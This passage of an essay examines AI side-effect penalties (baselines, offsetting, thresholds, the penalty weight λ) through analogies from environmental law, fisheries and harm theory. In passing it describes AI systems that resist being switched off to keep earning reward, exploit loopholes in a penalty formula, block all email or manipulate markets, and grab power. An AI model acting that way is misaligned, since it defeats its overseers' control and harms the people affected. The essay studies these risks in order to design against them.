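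| Case | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the belt | keeps it safe | may save it, then put it back | keeps it safe |
| Sushi on the belt | may take it from the customer | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
| Door and wind | closes the door | closes the door | leaves the door open |
| Car already moving | counts all traffic as impact | compares with a wreck | compares with a wreck |

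Whether a baseline is safe can depend on the car's speed at the start. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) describes a car that starts from rest. Once it is moving, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless the system brakes. With the previous-step baseline, the system is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates and has no reason to brake afterwards. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the car would still be parked and the pedestrian unhurt, so the system brakes. But if the system takes over a car already moving at speed, this same baseline compares its effects with the crash that inaction would have caused.

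### Attempts to separate good offsetting from bad

Closing the door after opening it is also offsetting, but people want the robot to do it. Vika argues that offsetting is bad when it undoes part of the objective, such as the safety of the vase on the belt, and good when it undoes only a means to the objective, such as opening the door. The proposed remedy is to keep inaction from the start as the baseline but change the task reward so that the system earns points at every step in which the task remains done. Putting the vase back on the belt would then reduce its reward. Alternatively, the designer could restart the baseline whenever the system earns a reward.

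Lindner and colleagues doubt that the first remedy is enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the system ignore other side effects of the rewarded states. Some tasks never reach a finished state. A system that keeps earning reward after finishing a task has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

Naiff and Goel add that whether a system should undo a change depends on how long ago it made the change. A robot should close a door it opened a minute ago, but reversing a change it made years ago may do serious harm, because other people have since made decisions that rely on it. They suggest a compromise, in which the system plans over a limited period and compares the result with inaction over that period. It would then clean up after itself in the short run without trying to undo its whole history. A ten-minute period would cover the door but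 not a house that people have since moved into. The right length depends on how quickly people come to rely on a change, which varies by task.

### Consequences that the task is supposed to have

The line between means and objective becomes harder to draw when a task has many consequences. Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI system to paint every car pink. People will notice the new colour, which counts as an impact when measured against inaction. A system that minimised this impact might interfere with people's eyesight to stop them noticing. Similarly, a system that cured cancer might kill enough people to return the death rate to its old level.

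A measure could exempt every effect that follows from completing the task. If the paint consisted of tiny machines that copy themselves and go on spreading after the last car is pink, that spread would be exempt too. Most people would say that noticing a pink car is acceptable and spreading paint is not, but calling an effect acceptable is a value judgment.

Yudkowsky considers whether effects could be judged by how common they are instead of how acceptable they are. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, while few release machines that copy themselves. But someone has to decide what counts as one way of painting a car, and the designer could change the proportions by describing some methods in more detail than others. People also don't always want the typical consequence; for example, a system that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to release less radiation than most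 shutdowns would.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph instead, in which arrows run from each variable to its children, the variables it directly affects. The designer would find the variable that represents the completed task and forbid the system from interfering with that variable's children, while leaving the system free to undo other effects.

The proposal handles several of the examples correctly without requiring a judgment about which outcomes are acceptable. A whole vase is a child of "the vase is off the belt", so the system must not break it. The open door is a cause of reaching the shop, not an effect of it, so the robot may close the door. The choice of paint causes the car to be pink, which causes people to notice. It also causes the machines to spread, but along a separate arrow that bypasses "the car is pink". The system must therefore leave people's eyesight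 alone, and it is still penalized for the spreading paint.

But the answer depends on how someone draws the graph. If the task node is "the car has a coat of this paint", the spreading machines become its children. In the cancer example, the cure keeps patients alive, which lowers the death rate, so the death rate is a grandchild of the cure. A rule that protects only children would let the system push the death rate back up. A rule that protects all later effects covers almost everything, because a cured patient eventually influences even the weather.

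The rule has a second difficulty, even with a perfect graph. Suppose the task is to shut down a power station, and a nearby hospital loses its electricity as a result. The blackout is a child of the completed task, so the rule bars the system from starting the hospital's generators. It treats the blackout like the survival of the cancer patients, because both are direct effects of success. Designers wanted an impact penalty precisely to cover what people forget to mention, so it is not enough to answer that whoever ordered the shutdown should have thought of the hospital. Lindner's team say that extending the idea to tasks without a goal state, such as running a chemical plant, is an open problem.

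### Existing, future and permitted conditions

Environmental assessors have fought in court over which baseline to use. They can compare a project with existing conditions, with the conditions they forecast for a future year without it, or with the conditions that current permits already allow. Using existing conditions is like comparing a machine's effects with the starting state, and using a forecast without the project is like comparing them with what would have happened if the machine had never acted. Permitted conditions differ from both because they depend on what somebody has a right to do.

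The oil company ConocoPhillips wanted to make low-sulphur diesel at its refinery in Los Angeles. The fuel would reduce pollution from vehicles, but making it required more steam, so the company would have to run its existing boilers and power plant harder. This would release more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and aggravate lung disease. The regional air district estimated the total increase at 237 to 456 pounds a day, of which 201 to 420 would come from the existing steam equipment. The district normally treated any increase above 55 pounds a day as significant.

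| Baseline | Increase counted against the project | Compared with 55 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| What the equipment was actually emitting | 237 to 456 pounds a day | about 4 to 8 times as much |
| What its permits allowed | 36 pounds a day | below |

The district chose the permitted baseline, found no significant effect and approved the project without a full environmental report. The California Supreme Court rejected that choice in *Comm. for Better Environ. v. So. Coast Air Quality, etc* (2010) and required a report. Any one boiler normally ran at full capacity only when another was down for maintenance, but under the district's baseline all four could have run at full capacity at the same time without any recorded impact. The court called such comparisons "illusory".

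ConocoPhillips had argued that its permits gave it a vested right to run the boilers at full capacity, and that a lower baseline would take that right away. The court based the baseline on actual operations rather than on what the permits allowed. California's lower courts had applied the same principle to unauthorized activity. In one case the baseline for a quarry included damage from earlier illegal mining, and in another the baseline for an airport expansion included flights operated without a required permit. A baseline of existing physical conditions is easy to defend as neutral, but it benefits anyone who damages the land before the assessment.

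Physical facts also leave room for choice. The California Supreme Court let the district decide how to measure varying emissions. Perkins Coie's *How Much Leeway Does a Lead Agency Have* (2020) reports that a court of appeal later let the same district use near-peak emissions instead of the average for another refinery project. If a refinery emits 300 pounds a day on average, 500 near its peak and 520 after the project, the increase is 220 pounds measured from the average and 20 measured from the near-peak level.

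In the next dispute, a public authority planned a light-rail line from Culver City to Santa Monica and measured its effects on traffic and air quality only against the conditions expected in 2030. By that comparison, delays at street crossings would not be significant and the air would be slightly cleaner. A court of appeal accepted this approach. It reasoned that population growth was "inevitable" and, according to Perkins Coie's summary, that a comparison with present traffic would give no practical information about a line that could not open before 2015.

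In the California Supreme Court's *Neighbors etc. v. Exposition Metro Line* (2013), a majority took the stricter view that existing conditions are the normal baseline, and that an agency may leave them out only if including them would be uninformative or misleading. The rail authority had not shown this, but the court let the project stand because it thought the omission had not deprived anyone of substantial relevant information. Perkins Coie's *Use Of Future Baseline In CEQA Analysis Approved By California Supreme Court* describes the vote as an unusual 3-3-1 split. Justice Liu, the single vote, agreed with the rule in *Neighbors for Smart Rail v. Exposition Metro Line Construction Authority* but could not confidently say that the public had lost no important information.

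All the candidate baselines in these cases were matters of fact. Anyone could read a permit, measure a boiler, or wait to see whether a traffic forecast was right. The judges disagreed about which fact an assessment should use, and they settled it by asking what the public needed to know. An AI designer can't settle the choice that way, because the penalty isn't meant to inform the public.

### Baselines that have already fallen

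A baseline of existing conditions depends on when observation starts. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995) that each generation of scientists accepts as normal the fish stocks it found at the start of its career. The grandfather of one of Pauly's colleagues, fishing off Denmark in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets. By the 1990s the tuna had gone from those waters, and a young scientist would not have thought of them as missing.

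Pauly also cited an estimate that Canada's Atlantic coast held less than a tenth of the fish and other exploitable animals it had held two centuries earlier. Suppose a stock has fallen from 100,000 tonnes to 10,000, and a new fishery would remove another 2,000. The loss is 20% of the existing stock but only 2% of the original. If a programme instead rebuilt the stock to 30,000 tonnes, it would triple the existing stock but leave it 70% below the original. A machine with a starting-state baseline would treat this recovery as a large impact, while one that used the sea's condition two centuries ago would treat it as a move back towards the baseline. Biologists can estimate both stocks, but they cannot determine by measurement which year to use.

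A forecast of decline creates a different problem when people can earn credit for preventing the decline. Under a biodiversity offset, a developer who destroys habitat in one place pays for a gain in another. The gain often comes from protecting woodland that would otherwise have disappeared, so assuming a faster decline makes the credited gain larger. *Locking in Loss* (Maron, Bull and colleagues, 2015) found that Australian offset policies assumed rates of decline as high as 4.2% a year and, on average, more than five times as steep as recent losses of vegetation.

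Suppose a developer clears 100 hectares and protects 174 hectares elsewhere for 20 years. The table uses the highest assumed rate of decline, an invented figure for the actual rate that is about a fifth as large, and a rate of zero.

| Without protection, the 174 hectares would | Loss prevented over 20 years | Balance after clearing 100 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| shrink by 4.2% a year | 100 hectares | 0 |
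| shrink by 0.8% a year | 26 hectares | −74 hectares |
| stay as they are | 0 | −100 hectares |

The developer can report "no net loss" in the first row and a heavy loss in the other two, although the trees are the same in all three. The first two rows differ because of a factual error, which better data on land clearing would correct. The third row differs from both because it uses a different standard, not because of an error. Even if the woodland were shrinking by 4.2% a year, the trade would only keep the total on that downward path, and people who want to stop the decline could reasonably object to calling that "no net loss".

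A more pessimistic forecast also benefits the developer, because it then has to protect fewer hectares. An AI system that predicts its own inaction baseline could benefit in the same way. If the penalty counts only losses, a system that overestimates how bad things would have become receives a smaller penalty for the damage it does.

### Theories of harm need a default too

Designers who measure harm instead of change may still need a point of comparison. Two teams formally defined harm in 2022, and both found that they needed one.

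Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Each leaves 80% of patients alive, but doctors prefer the first, because the second kills some people who would have lived. The team define the harm of an action as

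harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U is how well off the person is, and the expectation covers what might have happened to that same person if the agent had taken the default action. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

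The default also determines whether doing nothing can be harmful. Richens and colleagues contrast a bystander, who has no duty to the patient, with a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1. Both leave the patient untreated, and the patient's physical condition is the same in both cases. For the bystander, the default is no treatment, so the harm is zero. For the doctor, the default is treatment 1, which would have raised the chance of survival from 50% to 80%, so the expected harm is 0.3.

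*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. By its definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than both the default and an alternative outcome. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would call this harm, though many would if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where tips are expected, but not in much of Europe.

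Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can hide real harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, the doctor has taken the default action, so the formula gives zero. Richens and colleagues reply that this case is about the drug, not the doctor's conduct, so the right default is no treatment. They consider the rival definition too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. Neither team offers a general method for choosing the default, and both call this flexibility a feature. It is useful to a court, which can hear arguments about what a particular waiter or patient could expect, but less useful to a designer who has to fix the comparison before the machine starts work.

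### Is the default a fact or a norm?

Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline as a matter of fact. It represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or sensible. Its purpose is to filter out events the system did not cause, including terrible ones that would have happened without it. A commenter on Krakovna's post asked whether a baseline in which somebody dies should count differently from one in which nobody does. Krakovna answered that if developers had never switched the system on and someone had died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the system's impact. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen instead. A factual baseline has an advantage here, since engineers who disagree about ethics can still agree on what happens when a robot stays switched off.

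Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, write that the baseline should represent a safe policy, which is a norm. Their motorway example supports them. A driver who does nothing will crash, so a wreck is an accurate prediction of what follows from inaction but a useless standard for judging a driver. Krakovna's earlier paper had suggested a default such as following the road, but conceded that these defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

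The strongest evidence that facts are not enough comes from cases with the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues describe two cases in which Alice does something bad to Bob that prevents something worse. In the first, she steals one dollar from him and thereby prevents Eve from stealing two. In the second, she shoots him painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death and nobody can stop her. If we compare each outcome with what would have happened had Alice not acted, she harms Bob in neither case. Yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and many would say that the shooter did not. To match these reactions, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed in the first case and let it vary in the second, and they choose between the two methods by asking which harm is morally relevant.

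Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead and swerves into a safety fence, which injures its owner, Bob. The manufacturer compares the swerve with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob much more severely. Bob compares it with an alert, and claims that he could then have steered clear. The manufacturer had ruled out alerts because it assumed that drivers need 10 seconds to respond. Whether Bob could have reacted in time is a factual question, but whether he should have been given the chance is a value judgment, which the manufacturer made when it decided which actions the system could consider.

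Choosing a baseline involves two steps. The first is to name an alternative, such as "switched off", "running at the permitted level" or "given treatment 1". The second is to work out what would have happened under that alternative, which is a factual question, though it may be very hard. Naming the alternative is factual only if there is a single obvious one, as there often is for a robot that starts at rest in a quiet room with nobody relying on it. The robot's designer can then use "switched off" without knowing what anyone values.

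Once people depend on a machine, "switched off" is no longer the obvious baseline for measuring its effects. A system that controls a hospital ventilator has a doctor's role rather than a bystander's, and if it does nothing, the patient dies. The designer can choose "keep the patient breathing" as the baseline without a complete account of human values, so this baseline still passes the weakest test of neutrality. It fails the strictest test because the designer has to know that the system should keep the patient breathing.

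## When is an effect large enough to matter?

The choice of baseline determined how much extra pollution counted against the Los Angeles refinery, but the air district's limit of 55 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day determined whether that amount was significant. Increases of 54 and 56 pounds would do almost the same harm to people's lungs, so we can't explain why the limit is 55 by measuring the pollution. Such a limit is called a threshold, and assessors treat an effect above it as significant, or important enough to influence a decision. The designer of an AI system makes a similar choice when setting the penalty weight, λ.

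### Significance in American and European law

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, US agencies must write a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", but Congress did not define "significantly". In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that advises agencies on the Act, issued regulations that required agencies to consider an effect's context and intensity. Context is the setting in which the effect occurs, such as the nation, a region or one town. Felling five hectares of trees makes little difference to the nation's forests but may destroy a town's only wood. Intensity is the severity of the effect. The regulations listed ten considerations for judging it, including danger to public health, harm to endangered species, closeness to wetlands or parks, and how uncertain or "highly controversial"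 the effects were.

None of the ten factors had a numerical threshold. An agency can check whether a project would break a pollution law, but whether the project's effects are controversial depends on how people react. Courts generally took "controversial" to mean a real dispute about the size or nature of the effects, because otherwise public opposition alone could have made any project significant.

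The council replaced this test in 2020 with a shorter one, based on the affected environment and the degree of the effects. In 2024 it brought back context and intensity, left out controversy and added effects on the rights of tribes. The 2024 version also counted only harmful effects as significant, whereas under the 1978 regulations an effect could be significant even if the agency thought it beneficial on balance. Designers of AI impact measures have made both choices, since relative reachability counts only lost options and attainable utility preservation also counts gained ones.

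None of these versions is still in force. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that the council had relied on to bind other agencies, and the council withdrew its regulations that spring. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026. The Act still contains the word "significantly", but agencies now apply it mainly through their own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

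Congress has since changed the Act itself. The president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Johansson (*BAAJA and NEPA*, 2026) reports that the bill the Senate passed in November reduces the number of decisions that need a review and exempts whole categories of work, including some small infrastructure repairs that cost less than $10 million. Anyone can check the cost of a repair without making a value judgment, but cost is a poor guide to environmental damage, since a $9 million repair in a wetland may do more harm than a $50 million repair under a car park.

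The European Union uses numbers more openly. Its directive on environmental assessment always requires an assessment for some projects, including airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres and farms with more than 3,000 places for fattening pigs. For many smaller projects, member states decide case by case or set their own thresholds. Either way, they must consider the project's size, the sensitivity of its location, and the probability, duration and reversibility of its effects. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for using size alone. Ireland had required assessments only for peat extraction of 50 hectares or more, but the court held that even a small project can have significant effects in a sensitive place.

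### How assessors decide

The European thresholds determine which projects get an assessment, but somebody still has to judge whether the predicted effects are significant. In *The significance spectrum and EIA significance determinations*, Ehrlich and Ross (2015) draw on their experience of Canadian assessments to argue that this is a judgment about what is acceptable. In their account, the decision-maker first sets a threshold for each valued component (a feature of the environment that assessors study because people care about it), then weighs the evidence about the predicted effect and decides which side of the threshold it falls on. If the effect is unacceptable, the decision-maker asks whether mitigation could make the remaining effect acceptable.

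In the mine example, a biologist might predict that the deer herd will shrink by 30% for 20 years, but biology can't determine whether the people who hunt the deer should have to accept this. Ehrlich and Ross deny that such judgments are arbitrary, and compare the decision-maker to a judge weighing the evidence before finding someone guilty. But a judge applies a law that someone else wrote before the trial, whereas the decision-maker in their account may also set the threshold. If "significant" means "unacceptable", it is value-laden by definition, but that definition doesn't settle whether someone could derive a useful threshold from facts alone.

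Lawrence (2005), in *Significance Criteria and Determination in Sustainability-Based Environmental Impact Assessment*, advised the panel that reviewed a gas pipeline in northern Canada. Lawrence points out that assessors could always study more effects, over a larger area and a longer time, so someone has to decide where to stop. He distinguishes three approaches to significance:

- In the technical approach, experts break the question into parts and use scores or thresholds. They might call the loss of more than 10% of the deer's habitat significant.
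- In the collaborative approach, the people affected decide together with the assessors. The hunters and the mining company might agree on how large a loss is tolerable.
- In the reasoned-argument approach, an assessor makes a case from the evidence. The assessor might argue that a loss of 8% is significant because the deer need that land in winter.

The technical approach treats similar cases alike but can hide value judgments in its numbers. Collaboration makes those judgments explicit, though the result depends on who takes part. Reasoned argument can account for details such as the winter range, but a skilled writer can use it to defend almost any conclusion. Lawrence thinks that no approach can meet every goal of a good assessment, and that deciding which goals matter most is itself a judgment of significance. A regularizer is limited to the technical approach while the system is running,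 although its designer could choose the numbers beforehand through argument or consultation.

Assessors often do not explain their judgments at all. *Thresholds and criteria for evaluating and communicating impact significance in environmental statements* (Wood, 2007) examined how 30 British environmental statements dealt with effects on landscapes and views.

| How the statement defined significance | Share of the 30 statements |
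|---|---|
| No explanation | 37% |
| General definitions for all kinds of effect | 13% |
| Definitions written for landscapes or views | 50% |

Even the more detailed definitions had gaps. Six statements used a grid that combined the magnitude of a change with the sensitivity of the place, but the example Wood discusses barely explained what a "moderate" change was, or to whom it would seem moderate. Eight others described each level of significance in words, but one of these had no description for a moderate or large change to a moderately sensitive landscape. Wood chose the 30 statements for variety, so the percentages may not hold for Britain as a whole. Landscape is also probably the most subjective topic assessors deal with.

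*The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Murray, Wong and colleagues, 2018) examined all kinds of effects in ten assessments from British Columbia. The assessors used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of the valued components and relied mostly on reasoned argument. They hardly ever found a significant effect. When an effect exceeded a threshold, they always concluded that it was not significant. Their reasons included the limited area or duration of the effect, uncertainty in the model, and conditions that already exceeded the threshold without the project. Sometimes they switched to a less strict threshold.

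Such reasons can support different conclusions from the same measurements, as an invented example shows. Suppose the limit for dust in the air is 25 units, the current level is 27, and a mine would add 3. An assessor who asks whether the air will be over the limit finds a significant effect. An assessor who asks whether the mine will push the air over the limit finds no significant effect, because the air was already over it. An assessor who borrows a limit of 35 from another country also finds no significant effect, because the total would be only 30.

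Some of the reasons given in British Columbia may have been good, and ten assessments are a small sample. But uncertainty about a model can also be a reason for caution, and the assessors here never treated it as one. Wood notes that the developer supplies the information for an assessment and so has considerable control over the analysis.

### The case for fixed thresholds

One remedy is to take away the assessor's discretion. Murray and colleagues want governments to set legally enforceable thresholds. If a government fixes a limit before anyone proposes a mine, the mining company cannot adjust the limit to suit its plans, and two mines with the same effect get the same finding. Ehrlich and Ross agree that decision-makers should treat a breach of a government standard as significant, but add that an effect may meet every standard and still be significant for other reasons.

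The argument for binding limits is even stronger for an AI system. An assessor who sets a threshold aside has to publish reasons, and critics can attack them. Nobody reviews the reasoning of a system that maximizes a formula, so it can exploit any flexibility that the formula leaves. However, a fixed limit also lets the system do any amount of damage below it without penalty. If the limit for a refinery is 55 pounds of nitrogen oxides, the system will choose a plan that emits 54.9 pounds over one that emits none if the first plan is slightly more profitable.

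Setting a threshold in advance still requires a value judgment. A limit of 20 pounds would bind a company just as firmly as a limit of 55. But the judgment is made earlier, and usually by people with less at stake in the project, which is a good reason to trust it more.

### Do natural breakpoints settle what is acceptable?

Some thresholds seem to come from nature. Many animals struggle to find mates or defend themselves once their numbers fall too low, so a small population may keep shrinking even if people leave it alone. Biologists can describe this with a simple model:

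growth per year = r · N · (N/A − 1) · (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, K is the number the land can support, r sets the speed of growth, and A is the breakpoint. The expression is negative when N is below A, so the population shrinks until it dies out. Suppose A is 200 deer, K is 1,000 and r is 0.1. A herd of 250 grows by about 5 deer a year, but a herd of 150 shrinks by about 3 a year.

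A breakpoint is the point at which a slightly larger change has a much larger and less reversible result, which would make it suitable for an impact measure. It is also a better candidate for a value-free threshold than a 10% loss of habitat, because two biologists with opposite feelings about deer would calculate the same breakpoint. IAIA lists danger to a population's survival among its possible criteria for significance.

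But a breakpoint does not determine which side of it people should want to be on. On an island where rats eat the eggs of rare seabirds, conservationists try to push the rats below their breakpoint. The same formula describes both populations, and people would call the rats' collapse a success and the seabirds' collapse a disaster only because they prefer seabirds to rats.

The breakpoint also doesn't determine how close to it we should go. Suppose biologists estimate the deer's breakpoint at 200, with a standard error of 50 and normally distributed uncertainty. If people will accept a 5% risk that the herd is below its true breakpoint, they need to keep about 282 deer. For a 1% risk they need about 316, and for a 0.1% risk about 355. Better data would bring these figures closer together, but someone would still have to choose how much risk to accept.

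An effect can matter even if it leaves the herd well above a breakpoint. If a mine cuts the herd from 1,000 to 400, the deer will recover in time, but the hunters may lose much of their food for years. The answer also depends on which population is considered. IAIA's guidance points out that the loss of some local deer may be serious for people near the mine but unimportant in a region with a large and secure deer population.

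Many poisons have no observable effect at low doses, and regulators often start from the highest dose that did animals no observable harm. They commonly divide that dose by 100, using a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day becomes a limit of 0.05. These factors reflect both evidence about how sensitivity varies and a decision about how cautious to be. Other hazards may have no harmless dose. Regulators usually assume that the risk of cancer from radiation rises in proportion to the dose, so any limit above zero means accepting some cancers. Ehrlich and Ross mention that Alberta bases its air quality objectives on social, technical and economic factors as well as scientific ones.

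Breakpoints reduce how much a designer needs to know about people's values. People who disagree about how many deer a mine is worth may all agree that the herd should survive. A designer who relies on that agreement passes the weakest test of neutrality but not the strictest, because somebody has to know that people want to keep the deer and get rid of the rats.

### The penalty weight as a price and as a limit

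The penalty formula contains no threshold. The weight λ is an exchange rate between impact and reward, so its value depends on the units. If the designer of the chemical plant measures waste in kilograms instead of tonnes, λ has to be a thousand times smaller to produce the same behaviour. Lindner and colleagues observe that some measures, such as attainable utility preservation, already express impact in terms of reward, which reduces the need for λ to convert between units. The designer still has to decide how much reward to give up to reduce impact.

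An exchange rate between damage and reward permits any amount of damage if the reward is large enough. At a penalty of 12 points a tonne, the plant can release a hundred tonnes of waste if doing so earns more than 1,200 points. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore cap the reward for the task.

Lindner and colleagues also describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, which is a price that has the same effect as a limit. Suppose the plant can run at any speed. If it releases x tonnes of waste a day, it earns 20x − x² points, so each extra tonne earns less than the one before. Without a penalty, it would release 10 tonnes. Now suppose the designer wants to allow at most 4. At 4 tonnes, a little more waste earns points at a rate of 20 − 2 × 4 = 12 per tonne. If λ is 12, the score is

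20x − x² − 12x = 8x − x²

which is highest at x = 4. A price of 12 points a tonne and a limit of 4 tonnes therefore lead to the same decision, and a designer who picks λ = 12 has chosen a limit of 4 tonnes, perhaps without knowing it.

The penalty and the limit stop matching when the rewards change. If the price of the product doubles, the plant earns 40x − 2x² points. With λ still at 12, the score becomes 28x − 2x², and the plant releases 7 tonnes. To keep the waste at 4 tonnes, the designer would have to raise λ to 24. A limit of 4 tonnes would not need to change, and people who live near the plant could discuss it more easily than a penalty in points. Lindner and colleagues consider constraints a natural way to express some common safety problems.

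Turner's team suggested a different interpretation, in which λ roughly expresses how far the designer thinks the specified reward may be wrong. But the right amount of caution depends on a value judgment about how bad a mistake would be, as well as a belief about how likely it is. Suppose two designers both see a 10% chance that they have left something out of the reward. If one is building a toy and the other a controller for a chemical plant, they have good reason to set λ differently, unless the impact measure already reflects the difference in danger.

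### How lowering the weight can jump from paralysis to harm

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer who starts with a high λ and gradually lowers it could take a million steps while the system stays idle, and that the next step could skip the safe range and reach the dangerous one.

Suppose an AI system has to reduce spam in an office. It can do nothing, filter messages one by one, or block all email.

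| Plan | Reward | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter messages | 52 | 50 | 52 − 50λ |
| Block all email | 100 | 100 | 100 − 100λ |

Filtering beats doing nothing if λ is below 52/50 = 1.04. It beats blocking all email if λ is above 48/50 = 0.96. The system therefore does what people want only if λ is between 0.96 and 1.04. A designer who starts at 1.5 and lowers λ by 0.2 each time gets these results:

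| λ | Score for filtering | Score for blocking | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −23 | −50 | nothing |
| 1.3 | −13 | −30 | nothing |
| 1.1 | −3 | −10 | nothing |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | blocks all email |

Steps smaller than 0.08 could not miss the safe range, but the designer does not know the range's width in advance. The designer could test each value in a simulation, see the system block simulated email at 0.9, and then try 1.0. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. This helps if the simulation includes the harmful plan, but Armstrong and Levinstein are concerned about a system powerful enough to find plans that its designers have not thought of.

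Sometimes no value of λ is safe. If filtering earns 48 points instead of 52, it beats doing nothing only when λ is below 0.96 and beats blocking only when λ is above 1.04, so no λ makes filtering the best plan. A limit of 60 units of impact would still work, because it rules out blocking and filtering is better than doing nothing. A penalty on each unit of impact can replace a limit when the options change smoothly, as at the chemical plant, but it may fail when there are only a few separate options.

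The width of the safe range depends on the impact measure. In the original example, suppose the measure assigned 10,000 units to blocking all email instead of 100. Filtering would then be the best plan for any λ between about 0.005 and 1.04, and the designer who lowered λ in steps of 0.2 would have reached that plan at λ = 0.9. The exact value of λ hardly matters if the measure assigns much larger numbers to disasters than to ordinary work and the designer has capped the reward. With a measure that responds strongly to gains in power, a designer could therefore stop a takeover with only a rough idea of what impact is worth. This does not help with harms whose measured impact is close to that of the task itself.

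Armstrong and Levinstein's more basic worry is that useful work may itself have a large impact. If people notice that an AI system has done something, the news may spread and influence economic policy, philosophy or the future of AI. Suppose this adds 10,000 units to the impact of both filtering and blocking. Filtering then beats doing nothing only if λ is below about 0.005, but it still beats blocking only if λ is above 0.96. No λ meets both conditions, so the system either does nothing or blocks all email.

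Armstrong and Levinstein propose to exempt the effect that people want instead of lowering the penalty for every effect. In one version, an AI system recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device would have picked one if the system had been off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The system has to keep the world in which its advice succeeded similar to the world in which a lucky random pick succeeded. The owners get rich in both worlds, so their wealth does not count as an impact, but secretly manipulating the stock market would. Naming the desired result is a value judgment, but an easy one for the designer, who built the system to achieve it. Armstrong and Levinstein think people are much better at specifying the good they want from a machine than the harm they want to avoid.

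### A unit of impact

Turner tried in 2018 to give the size of an impact a meaning that did not depend on arbitrary points. He proposed to compare each plan with a mild reference action, such as making one paperclip:

impact in units = penalty for the plan ÷ penalty for the reference action

The designer would give the system a small budget of units and increase it until the system did something useful. If the unit is making one paperclip, with a penalty of 0.02, then filtering the office's email, with a penalty of 0.5, uses 25 units. As with the scale in attainable utility preservation, multiplying the points for every auxiliary goal by the same factor doesn't change the number of units. A budget of "25 paperclips" is also easier to understand than a λ of 0.9.

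But the unit can change with the situation. If the system is next to a machine that makes paperclips, the penalty for making a paperclip may be 0.02, but if it first has to move equipment across a factory, the penalty may be 0.1. The penalty for filtering email then falls from 25 units to 5, although the filtering itself has not changed. A budget of 10 units would forbid it in the first case and allow it in the second. If the reference action has no penalty, the formula requires dividing by zero.

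The designer also needs to know that making a paperclip is mild. This requires very little information about values, because almost nobody would object to one more paperclip. Deciding how many paperclips' worth of impact to allow requires more, which the unit does not provide. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses a self-adjusting λ but leaves the same kind of choice to the user, who sets the rate of violations and decides what counts as a violation.

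Lindner and colleagues suggest that a system could ask its designer for feedback when its measured impact is high, instead of subtracting a penalty. A threshold for asking does not have to mark the point at which an effect becomes unacceptable. Significance plays a similar role in American law, where an agency may approve a project with significant effects after studying them. The designer can set the threshold low, because a false alarm takes only some time and attention. But if the system asks too often, people may start to approve its requests without reading them.

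## How should many small effects be added up?

A system that asks permission before every large action can still do a lot of damage through small ones. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) describes how Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970. People converted hundreds of small tracts, one decision at a time. Nobody asked whether the two states should keep their marshes, though Odum thought the public would probably have said yes. The phrase "tyranny of small decisions" comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, whose example was the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but their separate choices to drive, fly or take the bus ended the service.

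The American regulations of 1978 tried to deal with this problem by requiring agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person" was responsible. *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) traces this definition through its repeal in 2020, return in 2022 and removal with the rest of the regulations in 2025.

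### How assessors add effects together

An ordinary assessment starts with a project and follows its effects outwards. *Cumulative effects assessment* (Therivel and Ross, 2007) explains that a cumulative assessment instead starts with something that receives effects and works out what all the plans, projects and activities together do to it. The mine and the deer herd can illustrate this with invented figures. The herd's range originally covered 10,000 hectares.

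| Step | In the deer example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a valued component | the deer, not the beetles in the same forest | a judgment about what people care about |
| Set limits in space and time | the herd's whole range, from before logging until 2050 | some biology and some judgment |
| List past and future actions | logging took 2,500 hectares and a road 600; the mine would take 700 and a possible gas field 900 | facts, and a judgment about how likely a future project must be |
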